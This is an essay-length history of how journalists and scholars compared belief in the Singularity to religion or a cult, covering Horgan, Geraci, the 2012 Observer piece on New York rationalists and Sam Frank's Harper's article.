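Zorpette conceded more than his title suggests. He acknowledged that some versions of the Singularity don't include everlasting life. He also regarded the brain as an odd and powerful computer, and thought engineers would eventually reproduce everything it does, including consciousness. He objected to the schedule, because a conscious machine 400 years from now is no comfort to somebody who is afraid of dying and needs it within 25. Three of his contributors, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, also expected conscious machines but doubted that anyone then alive would escape death by uploading.

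John Horgan, the science journalist who debated Kurzweil at that year's Summit, wrote the bluntest article in the issue. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quoted him calling the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Horgan found the longing for transcendence understandable in a world with terrorism, poverty and climate change, but he thought engineers should work on those problems instead of indulging in escapism.

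Horgan made the case to a general audience the next year in Newsweek, under the headline "Science Cult". Horgan (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil's vision of a 'Singularity'*, went through the fields that Kurzweil was counting on and found slow progress in each:

- In artificial intelligence, the pioneer Marvin Minsky had recently complained that computers lacked the common sense of a four-year-old and could not tell cats from dogs.
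- Neuroscientists could not agree on how the brain encodes information. The only really successful device for replacing a lost mental or sensory function was the artificial cochlea, which had restored hearing to more than 100,000 people.
- Researchers had run hundreds of trials of gene therapy without one unqualified success, and the treatments had killed some patients.
- The United States had spent more than $70 billion on cancer research since 1971, but death rates had fallen only slightly, mainly because fewer men smoked.

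This is an ordinary sceptical argument, and Horgan brings in religion only at the end, when he warns against "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". The word "cult" otherwise appears only in the headline. Carl Zimmer's report on the 2009 Summit linked to the essay.

In June 2010 Horgan responded in Scientific American to the New York Times article that had dismayed many Less Wrong readers. In *Singularity Schtick*, he called the article a puff piece and wrote of the "Singularity" cult, adding in brackets that the term was his and not the newspaper's. The Times had implied that an idea with so many accomplished supporters deserved to be taken seriously. Horgan answered that he knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He also began to doubt Kurzweil's sincerity, because Kurzweil was by then selling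 books, lectures, films, university courses and health supplements.

In 2014, Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the Singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and compared Vernor Vinge, who cited science-fiction stories in his 1993 lecture, to a prophet quoting scripture. The essay's most original argument compares Singularity forecasts to those stories. In *Colossus*, *The Terminator* and Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a machine becomes intelligent offstage or by accident, so the author never has to explain how. The essay argues that forecasters also skip the explanation when they assume that enough processing power will somehow produce a mind, and it calls this leap "faith".

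It supports this with a list of failed predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967, which was thirty years too early. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Minsky said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who lectured at Singularity University, told the magazine that researchers were not heading towards general AI but "just building better and better specialized systems".

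Some of the essayists' technical judgements have held up better than others. Programs could reliably tell cats from dogs within about five years of Horgan's Newsweek essay. Naam's description was fair in 2014, but general-purpose chatbots have since made it out of date. Much of the improvement came from more processing power, which Popular Science had ridiculed as brute force. Horgan was too gloomy about gene therapy, since regulators have approved treatments for an inherited form of blindness and for sickle-cell disease, but the sceptics are still right about immortality.

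### Testing the argument from resemblance

None of the essayists laid out the religious comparison formally, but its structure is roughly this:

1. Belief in the Singularity promises an end to death, a date, a transformed world and a prophet who saw it coming.
2. Beliefs with those features usually come from wishing.
3. So belief in the Singularity probably comes from wishing as well.

Readers were supposed to take one more step and conclude that the Singularity is probably not going to happen.

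The description fits some people's versions of the Singularity better than others. Horgan learned this from a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky for an online video programme. He later admitted in Scientific American that the conversation went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. When he interviewed Yudkowsky again in 2016, he asked how his views differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky listed many differences.

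| Feature | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| An end to death | Expects to live for hundreds of years and to bring back his dead father | Would like to go on living, but calls literal immortality "hard" |
| A date | 2029 for human-level machines, 2045 for the Singularity | None; no graph can show whether the threshold is near or far |
| A transformed world | Intelligence spreads through the universe | Possible, but the outcome is bad unless people do difficult work beforehand |
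| A prophet | Kurzweil | Arguably Yudkowsky, who tells people to check the evidence |

Kurzweil fits the description closely. Yudkowsky fits it in places, since he expected an enormous transformation and founded an institute to prepare for it. But he didn't promise rescue, and he told Horgan that people who describe the future as a default path to "great and wonderful times" are wrong. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because people had given it too many incompatible meanings. His wife Brienne told Horgan that "believing in" the Singularity was as odd an expression as believing in robotic trucking, though she confidently expected an intelligence explosion.

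The comparison with religion can be stretched to cover Yudkowsky too. Appleyard, writing in The Spectator, describes geeks who "worship a machine that has not yet been built" and casts Kurzweil as its Abraham or its John the Baptist. He says the machine may make people immortal or kill them, and if it kills them it is an Old Testament god. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford 2021), published in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, similarly defines technological millenarianism to include both a new golden age and the destruction of humanity. Warnings about nuclear war would also meet that definition. Scholars may have good reasons to study hopes of a golden age and fears of destruction together, but the suspicion of wishful thinking is much weaker once extinction also counts, because it rested on the promise of something people want.

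Fear can also be attractive. A person who believes that the world is in danger, and that only a small group understands why, has an exciting and important role. Yudkowsky's early change of mind, from wanting to hurry superhuman AI along to fearing it, gives some reason to doubt that this attraction explains his view. The change is hard to see as a drift towards a more comforting belief, although he kept his central role.

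History gives some support to the claim that such beliefs usually come from wishing. First Things' *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common* appeared in May 2011, the day before the preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture. It contrasted the jokes about Camping with the "very respectful coverage" that Time and The New York Times had given the Singularity. Camping's date passed without incident, as such dates always have, so someone who knows only that a person has announced a date for the world's transformation should bet against it.

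Zorpette's point about convenient timing also has some force against Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045. One of Kurzweil's books on health has the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, so he had a personal stake in the schedule. But the pattern of failure depends on which predictions one counts. Religious prophecies of the end have all failed, while forecasts that engineers will eventually build some machine that breaks no known law of nature have succeeded much more often, although the dates are often badly wrong. Simon's prediction that a computer would beat the chess champion came true, but thirty years late.

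Even if wishing explains why people believe in the Singularity, it does not follow that the Singularity will not happen. Horgan asked Yudkowsky in 2016 why he was wrong to call it an escapist fantasy that distracts from war and climate change. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky replied in Scientific American. He then described the fact that would settle the matter. Suppose an AI makes an improvement of size *d* to itself, and the improved version can then find a further improvement of size *kd*. If every round works the same way, the total gain is

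*d* + *kd* + *k*²*d* + *k*³*d* + …

If *k* is less than 1, the sum levels off at *d*/(1 − *k*). With *k* at one half, the total is only twice the first improvement. If *k* is greater than 1, each step is larger than the last. With *k* at 1.1, the fiftieth further improvement is about 117 times the size of the original. A real system would not keep the same *k* forever, but Yudkowsky claimed that *k* would stay above 1 long enough to produce superintelligence. Whether it does depends on algorithms and is unaffected by anyone's longing for heaven.

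Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs that Yudkowsky's readers knew well, makes the same point precisely. Let *E* be the observation that some people find the Singularity comforting. *E* should change the odds of an intelligence explosion by the ratio

P(*E* | explosion possible) / P(*E* | explosion impossible).

Some people would find the idea comforting in either case, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely move.

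Yudkowsky overstated his case when he added that judging a forecast by the forecaster's psychology "never works". A Newsweek reader in 2009 had no way to estimate *k* and had to decide how far to trust Kurzweil, so it was relevant that Kurzweil badly wanted the prediction to be true and sold products connected with it. Motives matter when readers have to take someone's word, but not when they can check the argument themselves. Horgan's remark about Catholics and Buddhists also supports this, since the intelligence of an idea's believers no more settles whether it is true than their wishes do.

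The most charitable reading of Horgan is that he used religion to explain why people believed in the Singularity, not to prove them wrong. He first concluded that the science was nowhere near delivering what Kurzweil promised, then asked why intelligent people believed it anyway. That order is reasonable, but it means his case against the Singularity depends entirely on the science, and the comparison with religion adds nothing if the science turns out differently.

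His complaint about distraction has the same weakness. Yudkowsky agreed that if superintelligence would never be a problem, his institute was wasting money that could have bought mosquito nets. But if it would be, the children saved by those nets might grow up only to be killed by an AI. People have to decide which is more likely before they can call either concern a distraction.

### What the scholars compared

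Scholars of religion were meanwhile making the comparison in much more detail, and drawing more modest conclusions. Robert Geraci, who teaches religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for ideas he found in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, set these books beside ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, later summarised the parallel in four parts:

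| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer in a corrupt world | Minds learn slowly, forget and die |
| A new world | God establishes a perfect kingdom | Computation spreads across the universe |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |

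This comparison is tighter than the magazines', and some of the evidence comes from its subjects. Kurzweil described his work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Geraci also argued that these hopes came from the religious culture around the authors. He pointed to Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas had led people to think about robots quite differently. The roboticist Masahiro Mori said that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, and factories once invited Shinto priests to perform rituals for new industrial robots. The contrast makes a cultural influence plausible, though anecdotes from two countries can't establish how strong it is.

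Geraci declined to say whether the predictions were false. He wrote that the promises shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible", so the public should know where they come from. As evidence of their reach, he cited a 2007 report by a US congressional committee and a survey of robot hobbyists, 30 percent of whom had read at least one of the books. He also took the IEEE Spectrum issue as a sign of success. He said most of its contributors thought a computer equal to the brain was at least centuries away, but the editors had still considered the Singularity worth a special report.

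Geraci borrowed a broad definition of religion from the historian David Chidester, who describes it as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism clearly fits this definition, and perhaps much philosophy and science fiction would too. Calling a movement religious in this sense does not insult it or imply that it is mistaken. Geraci also lists hardly any authors from Yudkowsky's side of the argument. Syed Mustafa Ali, one of the contributors whom Geraci and Robinson introduce, criticises Geraci for leaving out the history of race and colonialism.

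Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, took the joke comparing the Singularity to the Rapture seriously in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012). He compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, who told evangelicals in his 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* that the end might come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the transformation will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil also discusses the possibility that advanced civilisations leave this universe for another, which reminded Cole-Turner of believers rising into the sky.

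In Lindsey's account, God rescues the faithful, and technology mostly makes human wickedness more destructive. Kurzweil instead expects the rescue to come from technology, with something like a god appearing only at the end, as a product of the process. Cole-Turner found Kurzweil's confidence in a good outcome closer to that of gentler evangelicals such as Rob Bell, who wrote *Love Wins*.

Cole-Turner considered whether centuries of Christianity had taught people to expect a radically different future or whether the futurists were inventing a new religion, but he did not choose between these explanations. He also did not predict that the Singularity would fail. The first Christians expected the resurrection of all the dead within a few decades and revised their beliefs when it did not come. Cole-Turner wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether Kurzweil's followers would have to do the same.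 He praised Vinge as one of the few who saw that the Singularity might be dangerous, but surprisingly omitted the Singularity Institute, which had been warning about this for nearly a decade when his article was published.

James Hughes, the sociologist who had argued with Bailey at the 2007 Summit, was himself a transhumanist. Hughes (2008) noted in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* that people sometimes dismiss talk of technological utopia or catastrophe as millennial hysteria. He agreed that such talk often follows old religious patterns and that each pattern brings its own errors, such as exaggerating a danger, overlooking one, or becoming fatalistic and doing nothing. He wanted people to learn these patterns so that they could correct for them and assess the remaining risk properly.

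In a later article, *The politics of transhumanism and the techno‐millennial imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) placed transhumanism in a much longer history. He argued that people had always wanted to transform their bodies and societies, and that before the Enlightenment they could express this only through religion and magic, while afterwards they also pursued it through science and political reform. This history weakens the argument that religious ancestry discredits a project, because modern medicine has the same ancestry and can now often cure sick children for whom people could once only pray.

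### The cult charge

The magazine essays contain plenty of evidence for the religious comparison and almost none for the cult charge. *Common Properties of Potentially Destructive and Dangerous Cults* (Brailey, 2007) reproduces the psychologist Margaret Singer's list of signs of a dangerous cult. The list begins with an authoritarian structure in which members regard the leader as the supreme authority and have no appeal to anyone outside the group. A writer would have to talk to members and former members to find such signs. Zorpette, Horgan and the Popular Science writer did not report doing so.

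The essays' main target, Kurzweil, was also an unlikely cult leader, because his readers, customers and admirers could lose interest in him without consequence. Horgan saw some of them in person at the 2008 Summit, where the organisers had invited him to attack their most famous speaker. He recalled in 2025 that the audience laughed when he told them he had once turned into a godlike cosmic computer while on drugs and had not enjoyed it. Authoritarian groups don't usually invite a critic to speak and laugh at his jokes, though a group that does so could still be wrong about the future.

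Popular Science had earlier published the opposite view of people in Kurzweil's circle. In January 2010, as Geraci notes, a writer for the magazine who had visited Singularity University rejected the word "cultish" and called the participants "stunningly sane brainiacs". This judgment was based on a visit, while the later, harsher one was based on books and films, but a short visit to a paid course would not reveal much about pressure on committed members.

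Yudkowsky had taken the question more seriously than these critics did. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with an allegation that Wikipedia's senior administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. He argues that such behaviour can arise without any moral flaw in wanting to organise the world's knowledge. Ordinary people in ordinary groups divide the world into insiders and outsiders, he says, so any cause will drift towards cultish behaviour unless its members work against it. According to a summary reprinted on Less Wrong, neither a good idea nor a focus on rationality protects a group from this drift.

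A few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Cultish Countercultishness* that people who anxiously ask whether their group is a cult are usually looking for reassurance, which is easy to find. They read that cults deprive members of sleep, notice that their own group does not, and stop worrying. He compared this to deciding that an animal cannot be a cat because it has no fur.

These essays show that Yudkowsky knew about the danger, but not that his followers avoided it, since a leader can warn against deference and still receive a great deal of it. Later reporting found several cult-like groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that several interviewees thought the Sequences provided the raw material for a cult, but that Yudkowsky showed little interest in running one. The essayists of 2008 to 2014 could not have discovered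 any of this by comparing Kurzweil's books with the Bible. The later comparison of CFAR's workshops with est, a self-improvement seminar of the 1970s, at least concerned something a reporter could attend.

### Horgan after ChatGPT

Horgan returned to the subject in October 2025 and admitted that ChatGPT had "caught me by surprise". In 2008 he had treated the Singularity as a joke and its believers as a harmless cult for techies. Now, he wrote, the cult scared him because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. He argued that chatbots were changing the culture whether or not the investment bubble burst. Some of the richest men in the world, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Thiel, had adopted some version of the Singularity and become close to Trump, who was cutting regulation of AI. Horgan recommended *More Everything Forever*, a hostile book about these men by Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist.

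He repeated his 2008 sentence about "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies" and said he stood by it, because the mind was still a mystery and there had been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness. This undervalues the cancer drugs that recruit the immune system, which have given some patients years of extra life, but it is true that nobody has conquered the disease. His case was weaker on AI. Slow progress in AI was the first item in his Newsweek essay, but by 2025 he was worried that progress was too fast.

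Horgan still calls the Singularity a cult, but he now means something different by it. In 2009 he used the word for people who believed Kurzweil's predictions on poor evidence. By 2025 he was using it for billionaires whose pursuit of AI, he argued, was damaging the environment, increasing inequality and making a world war more likely. His later complaints are about what powerful people do to everyone else, and would be just as serious if all of Kurzweil's predictions came true.

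## The New York Observer on a local rationalist circle, 2012

While the essayists who called the Singularity a cult mostly knew it from books, Nitasha Tiku wrote about people who had built part of their social life around such ideas. Her article, "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set", appeared on the cover of the gossipy New York Observer in July 2012. It described the local Less Wrong group and covered the members' parties and love lives in detail.

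Tiku wrote that Less Wrong was fixated on a branch of futurism "more at home in a 3D multiplex than a graduate seminar". She added that the members' name for themselves, rationalists, made it "a lot harder to dismiss them as a 'doomsday cult'". Readers could take this as a compliment or as a hint that the name gave the group unearned respectability. Three months later, The Verge's report on the last Summit made a similar half-denial about the institute.

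### A reporter at a private party

Tiku listened to people who were not making speeches and who may not have known that they were talking to the press. Speakers at a Singularity Summit, by contrast, knew that reporters were listening. On a panel there in 2009, Vassar asked the speakers when they had realised they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

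That allegation comes from a Less Wrong thread about the article, also headed *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*. One commenter wrote that Tiku had come to a private party announced on a semi-public list and talked to guests without telling them she was a reporter. Tiku does not reply in the thread, so it gives only one side. If the account is right, the guests had no chance to decide what they were willing to see in print. Journalists' codes of ethics usually accept such methods only when the public needs the information and a reporter cannot get it openly. The semi-public announcement weakens the complaint a little, and one reader who was not at the party thought the guests careless for not suspecting that a stranger might be a reporter.

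Accurate reporting can still invade people's privacy. Someone might be open about being bisexual at an after-party with friends but not want a fact-checker from a national paper to confirm it. This example comes from *Some post-EAG thoughts on journalists*, a forum post about the conferences of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

Few people in the thread said Tiku had invented anything. One thought "almost nothing in the piece is false" and called this an incredible achievement for a "fluff journalist". A former member of the New York group confirmed that its members enjoyed silly things such as cuddle piles and did not much care about looking dignified in front of each other. The critics objected more to the tone. One complained of writers who mock people "purely through framing and quotations" and said a writer who wants to editorialise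 should do it openly. But another commenter pointed out that the paper could have used the same material to write something much more damning.

Members also disagreed about whether New York was typical. Malo, who started the thread, said the article did not match the groups in Toronto and Waterloo, Ontario. Someone else said the same of London and Edinburgh, but thought the article was close to what a tabloid would write about Berkeley. This person also said the Berkeley and New York groups were quite unlike those anywhere else. Tiku could have described her subjects correctly and still given readers a false idea of Less Wrong as a whole. But the Singularity Institute had its office in Berkeley, so if the comparison is right, the groups that most resembled her description included the one closest to the leadership.

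### Thiel's money

Tiku reported that the Thiel Foundation had given the institute at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as the next largest donor. Thiel's support was already public, but earlier articles had been vaguer about the amount. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) said only that Thiel had given more than $100,000. Tiku's figure is about two-thirds of the total MIRI now lists for the foundation.

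She then added, in brackets, that the institute's tax form for 2010 showed assets of $462,470. Her figure for Thiel's gifts was more than twice that, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the gifts had built up over several years, while the assets were what remained at the end of one year after the institute had paid its staff and bills. Revenue is a better measure of how much the institute depended on Thiel, and he probably provided a little over a quarter of it in 2010.

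One commenter in the *Faith, Hope, and Singularity* thread considered the passage about Thiel more important than anything Tiku wrote about private lives. The commenter had admired Yudkowsky as a self-taught man who built a large community and a half-million-dollar charity, but now concluded that a billionaire had "almost singlehandedly funded his operations". The commenter also wondered whether Less Wrong discouraged political arguments to avoid offending Thiel, a libertarian.

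"Almost singlehandedly" is an exaggeration, and the commenter offered no evidence for the theory about politics. But the commenter was right that the funding mattered, because the institute was asking the public for money, and a donor that large could influence what it worked on or whom it was willing to criticise. Hagey (2025) also links Thiel's support for Yudkowsky to the founding of today's AI companies, reporting that Thiel's conversations with Sam Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI.

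Thiel also complained in these years that technology was advancing too slowly, which seems odd for a backer of the Singularity. A reader in the thread replied that this was "antisingularity" only in Kurzweil's sense, and that almost everyone at the institute might be too. Someone can want a safe intelligence explosion without believing that progress has recently been fast.

### Private lives as evidence

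Tiku called Yudkowsky "messianic", gave his IQ as 143 and linked to his OkCupid dating profile, where he wrote about his sexual tastes and being polyamorous.

He had been open about all of this. In an author's note to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, he told readers that he was in long-term relationships with three women, who also had other partners. He apologised in advance to any "19th-century old fogies" who might take offence at "our more advanced culture". A supporter of the institute recalled being appalled by the note, because the novel was one of the community's best recruiting tools. The institute presented itself as the charity that did the most good per dollar. Talk of the Singularity already made many people suspicious, and the supporter saw no sense in giving them another reason to leave. Another reader wanted "pure-play Xrisk reduction", meaning work on threats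 to humanity's existence without a social experiment attached. Someone else liked having a leader who did not tailor every remark to avoid offending useful people.

All of them were arguing about publicity. In the *Faith, Hope, and Singularity* thread, a commenter called scientism argued instead that the dating profile showed where the group's advice might lead. Scientism said that people who set themselves up as experts on ethics and rationality should expect others to examine how they live, "and rightly so". A commenter called pjeby answered that the criticism amounted to "this is weird, and weird is bad", with no explanation of what was bad about it or for whom.

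Scientism's principle is sound. The rationalists said that clearer thinking would help people make better decisions in ordinary life, and CFAR was starting to charge for lessons in it, so the lives of the people who had practised longest were some evidence of whether it worked. But a party is a poor place to gather that evidence. The members' relationships were not necessarily failures because they were unusual. To learn anything from them, a reporter would have to find out whether the members were happy, how long the relationships lasted, and whether the same people would have lived that way without Less Wrong.

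Scientism had a stronger point about power. Yudkowsky was the best-known person in a small community, and his profile encouraged women who might feel shy to approach him. Scientism read this as a leader advertising to his followers and worried that he might be abusing his position. Scientism based this suspicion on the profile's wording, not on a complaint from anyone who had answered it. Another member replied in the *Faith, Hope, and Singularity* thread that a cult leader would choose secrecy, while Yudkowsky's openness invited scrutiny. That is a fair answer to the charge of concealment, but openness does not remove a difference in status. A reporter could have talked to people who had left to investigate whether that difference did any harm.

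Readers learned almost nothing about the group's beliefs from the other personal details. One commenter asked of the IQ figure, "who cares?" Neither Yudkowsky's IQ nor the way the New York rationalists behaved at parties affects whether his argument about self-improving machines is sound.

### The removed link

Malo had opened the thread with a link to the article and asked whether it was accurate and whether it was a good introduction for people who had never heard of Less Wrong. Yudkowsky removed the link from the post. He commented that "we consider this tabloid reporting", and that the site's policy was not to reward trolling, by reporters or anyone else, with publicity or a higher rank on Google. He wrote that he would not remove the link again if Malo restored it, but he politely asked Malo to leave it out. He added that Malo should feel free to delete the whole post.

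Search engines treat a link partly as a recommendation, so a link from Less Wrong could have helped the article rank higher in searches for the group or for Yudkowsky. Several members already wrote "phyg" instead of "cult", moving each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, so that search engines would not connect the word with the site.

There is a reasonable case for refusing to help with an article one thinks unfair. Newspapers depend on attention, so they have little reason to be fair if the people they mock send them as many readers as the people they treat fairly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion after The New York Times published an article about a rationalist blogger in 2021. Aaronson (2021) wrote that working with the article's reporter again would reward practices that were "making the world worse", and that this outweighed even his extreme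 commitment to openness. But Aaronson was withholding his own help, whereas Yudkowsky had changed a post that somebody else had written.

The objections drew many upvotes. One member thought Yudkowsky should have asked Malo first, since very few people would have refused. The member also believed that Malo worked for the institute, which would have made the offer to restore the link harder to accept. (Malo was probably Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023.) Another member looked for the policy in the site's published rules and could not find it. The nearest thing was an old essay in which Yudkowsky described the "horrible feeling of violation" when a reporter first did a hatchet job on him. That experience makes his reaction easier to understand, but members could hardly have known that it had led to a rule.

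They may also have had an obvious precedent in mind. In July 2010 a user called Roko had posted a thought experiment about a future AI that might punish people who had known about it and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. The ban made the idea famous, and some members complained at the time that suppressing it had hurt the site's reputation more than the idea itself had.

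Yudkowsky's defenders found the fuss over the Observer link absurd. One was surprised to see people "go all libertarian" because Yudkowsky did not want to improve the Google rank of a "half-assed article". Removing the link was certainly much milder than the 2010 ban. Yudkowsky announced and explained the removal, let the criticism stand and allowed Malo to reverse the decision. The commenter who had asked about Thiel's money still thought the removal showed embarrassment, and suspected that the group might hide its inner circle's behaviour from newer followers, as Scientology does. That theory is hard to believe given Yudkowsky's author's note and public dating profile.

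Removing the link was still a mistake, because Malo had asked readers to judge whether the article was accurate, and they now had to rely on what other members said about it. The person with the most power over the site was also the person the article had embarrassed most, so even an honest reason for the removal would look like an excuse. Removing the link also didn't keep curious readers from finding the article. One member noticed that a newcomer had joined Less Wrong after reading it and finding it interesting, so the member searched for it, found it easily and posted the address in a comment. But a reader outside the United States wrote that the article had made them less interested in flying over to meet the American rationalists.

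The dispute was settled when the link soon returned to Malo's post with a "nofollow" tag, a request to search engines not to count the link as a recommendation. Readers could open the article without the link raising the Observer's search ranking. Yudkowsky had said he wanted to prevent only that and the publicity itself. Comments could not carry the tag, so the member who had posted the address in a comment was politely asked to remove it.

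## Harper's among the rationalists, 2013–2015

Sam Frank carried a recorder, and at least Yudkowsky knew about it. As Frank was leaving Yudkowsky's office in July 2013, Yudkowsky said he had one more thing to say and suggested that Frank turn the recorder back on. Readers on Less Wrong later complained about Frank's tone, but his methods caused much less anger than Nitasha Tiku's visit to a private party.

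Frank was a senior editor at Triple Canopy, an arts magazine in New York. His article ran for eleven pages in the January 2015 issue of Harper's, under a title adapted from a line in *The Terminator*. By then he had spent long enough with the rationalists to follow their arguments, but he still disliked much of what he took to be their politics.

### How he got in

Frank's reporting for Harper's began by chance in June 2013, when he walked out of a talk at the Global Future 2045 congress and Vassar, whom he had never met, asked him in the lobby what he had thought of it. Vassar then compared physicists with biologists, working out the standard deviations aloud, and explained how he was going to save the world. Frank went home with a headache, but he looked for Vassar again the next morning because he had never heard anyone talk like that.

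| Date | Place | People Frank met |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Global Future 2045 congress, New York | Vassar, on two days |
| July 2013 | MIRI's office, Berkeley | Yudkowsky |
| July 2013, from the next day | CFAR workshop at the Rose Garden Inn, Berkeley | Participants and teachers, and Vassar at the closing party |
| 4 January 2014 | "Day of the Idealist" at a mansion in Atherton, California | Start-up founders, students and a Less Wrong member who worked for Thiel |
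| February 2014 | Meetup in Manhattan for Ethereum, a planned rival to Bitcoin | A volunteer for the project and forty or fifty visitors |
| March 2014 | Harvard University | Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor |

These scenes cover about ten days, spread over nine months. Frank read a great deal in between. He gave up on Less Wrong the first time but went back to it, and he eventually read thousands of screens of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which he thought was a self-satisfied parable with jokes. He later told Less Wrong's readers that ideas he had found weird came to seem more normal only after months of exposure.

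Most of the ten days were special occasions, though, and people at a workshop or a networking party are trying to make an impression. Frank saw MIRI at work for part of one day, when young men lay on beanbags among whiteboards of equations. He doesn't describe anyone's home life or anyone who had joined the rationalists and then left.

### What the extra time bought

Frank could interview people more than once, which helped most with Vassar. At their first meetings, Vassar listed several "countdowns" running at once, to the collapse of civilisation, to environmental ruin or nuclear war, and to an AI that its makers could not control. Frank met him again a month later, rode in his car late at night, and asked whether the rationalists were really going to save the world, and from what.

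Vassar answered that certain reasoning skills, which most people assume are common, survived in about one person in three thousand. He expected an almost total cultural transition between 2020 and 2035. By then, older people would be too out of date and bankrupt to run anything, so the young would inherit the institutions whether they were ready or not. He counted the Occupy Wall Street protesters among the heirs, and complained that they had no goals or theory of how the world worked. He wanted the young to learn to argue and reason before they took over.

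Frank gently pressed Vassar about elitism. Vassar took this as a complaint that rationalists put people off, and agreed that this was unfortunate. Frank tells his readers he meant instead that rationalism was itself "a failure of the imagination". As far as the article shows, he did not say so in the car, so Vassar had no chance to answer the article's most serious criticism.

Frank's interview with Yudkowsky was shorter but went further into the ideas than earlier features had. Frank wore a T-shirt from a mathematics camp he had attended at fifteen, printed with a summary of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt was a fair guide to his abilities, then talked for eight minutes about probability and game theory. Frank does not try to reproduce that talk, but he does explain "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a Friendly AI should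 aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together", then act on it.

In Maisonneuve, Abou Farman had asked whose values such a machine would have. Yudkowsky's proposal offers a sort of answer, which is that it would have everyone's values, after correction. Frank doubted that even one person's wishes, let alone humanity's, would be consistent once a computer had extended them in this way. The objection is a good one because the proposal gives the machine clear guidance only where the extended wishes agree.

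Frank took part in the CFAR workshop and liked a lot of it. He found intense discussion at every free moment, real interest in testable ideas, and relief among people who had spent years without anyone to talk to. Somebody stuck a note on the wall that ended "I am not alone." A German student called Benja, who had come to stop procrastinating, told Frank that the danger from AI still seemed like "crazy talk" to part of his brain, but the probabilities had persuaded him. Benja put the chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion at about 30 percent. On the last afternoon Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, wept as he told the group how lucky they were to live at a time when people knew something about their own minds.

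The ugliest scene was a discussion in Atherton about how mathematicians struggled to find sexual partners, which Frank did not hear himself but learned of from his friend Courtney. Somebody suggested that employers hire prostitutes to save the mathematicians time. When Courtney asked whether anyone could imagine a female mathematician, someone answered that such women could be the prostitutes. Frank considered the workshop more rigorous than this event, and the article does not connect the event to CFAR or MIRI. But a reader who had just finished the workshop pages could easily have assumed that the speakers were the same people.

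### A narrator from Occupy Wall Street

Frank describes his own politics before he introduces any rationalists. He had been to socialist summer camp. On 1 October 2011 he joined an Occupy march out of curiosity and was handcuffed on the Brooklyn Bridge three hours later. He spent part of the night in a cell with some left-wing environmentalists and decided that all but a quarter of their ideas were nonsense. He treats the rationalists in much the same way, listening to everything in case some of it is worthwhile.

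Months after the police cleared the protesters' camp, Frank found notes on Peter Thiel's Stanford lectures that a law student named Blake Masters had posted online. Thiel, who had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, told the students that company founders could save the world. Frank hated this but could not stop reading. He even took up CrossFit, the exercise programme that Masters followed.

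Frank makes little use of *The Singularity Is Near* or the Bible. He does use religious words, calling Vassar an "eschatologist", someone concerned with the end of the world, among "acolytes of eternal life", and Less Wrong "confoundingly scholastic". But these words describe people's manner, and he builds no argument on them. He never calls the rationalists a cult. When he writes of "true believers", he means Ethereum's supporters, whom he compares to the people he met at Occupy and whose hopes he partly shared.

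Frank argued that Thiel and the rationalists had given up on people governing themselves together and had put their trust in a gifted few. At the workshop almost everyone found politics tribal and upsetting, and conversation soon went back to philosophy and mathematics. He wrote that everyone in Atherton was a capitalist and "postpolitical". Frank wanted technology that would leave ordinary people with a say, and he thought Ethereum might provide it. Its users would be able to write contracts that ran automatically, without a bank or a court. A neighbourhood could set up a mutual-aid fund that paid out when a member lost a job, and might go on to create its own currency and voting system.

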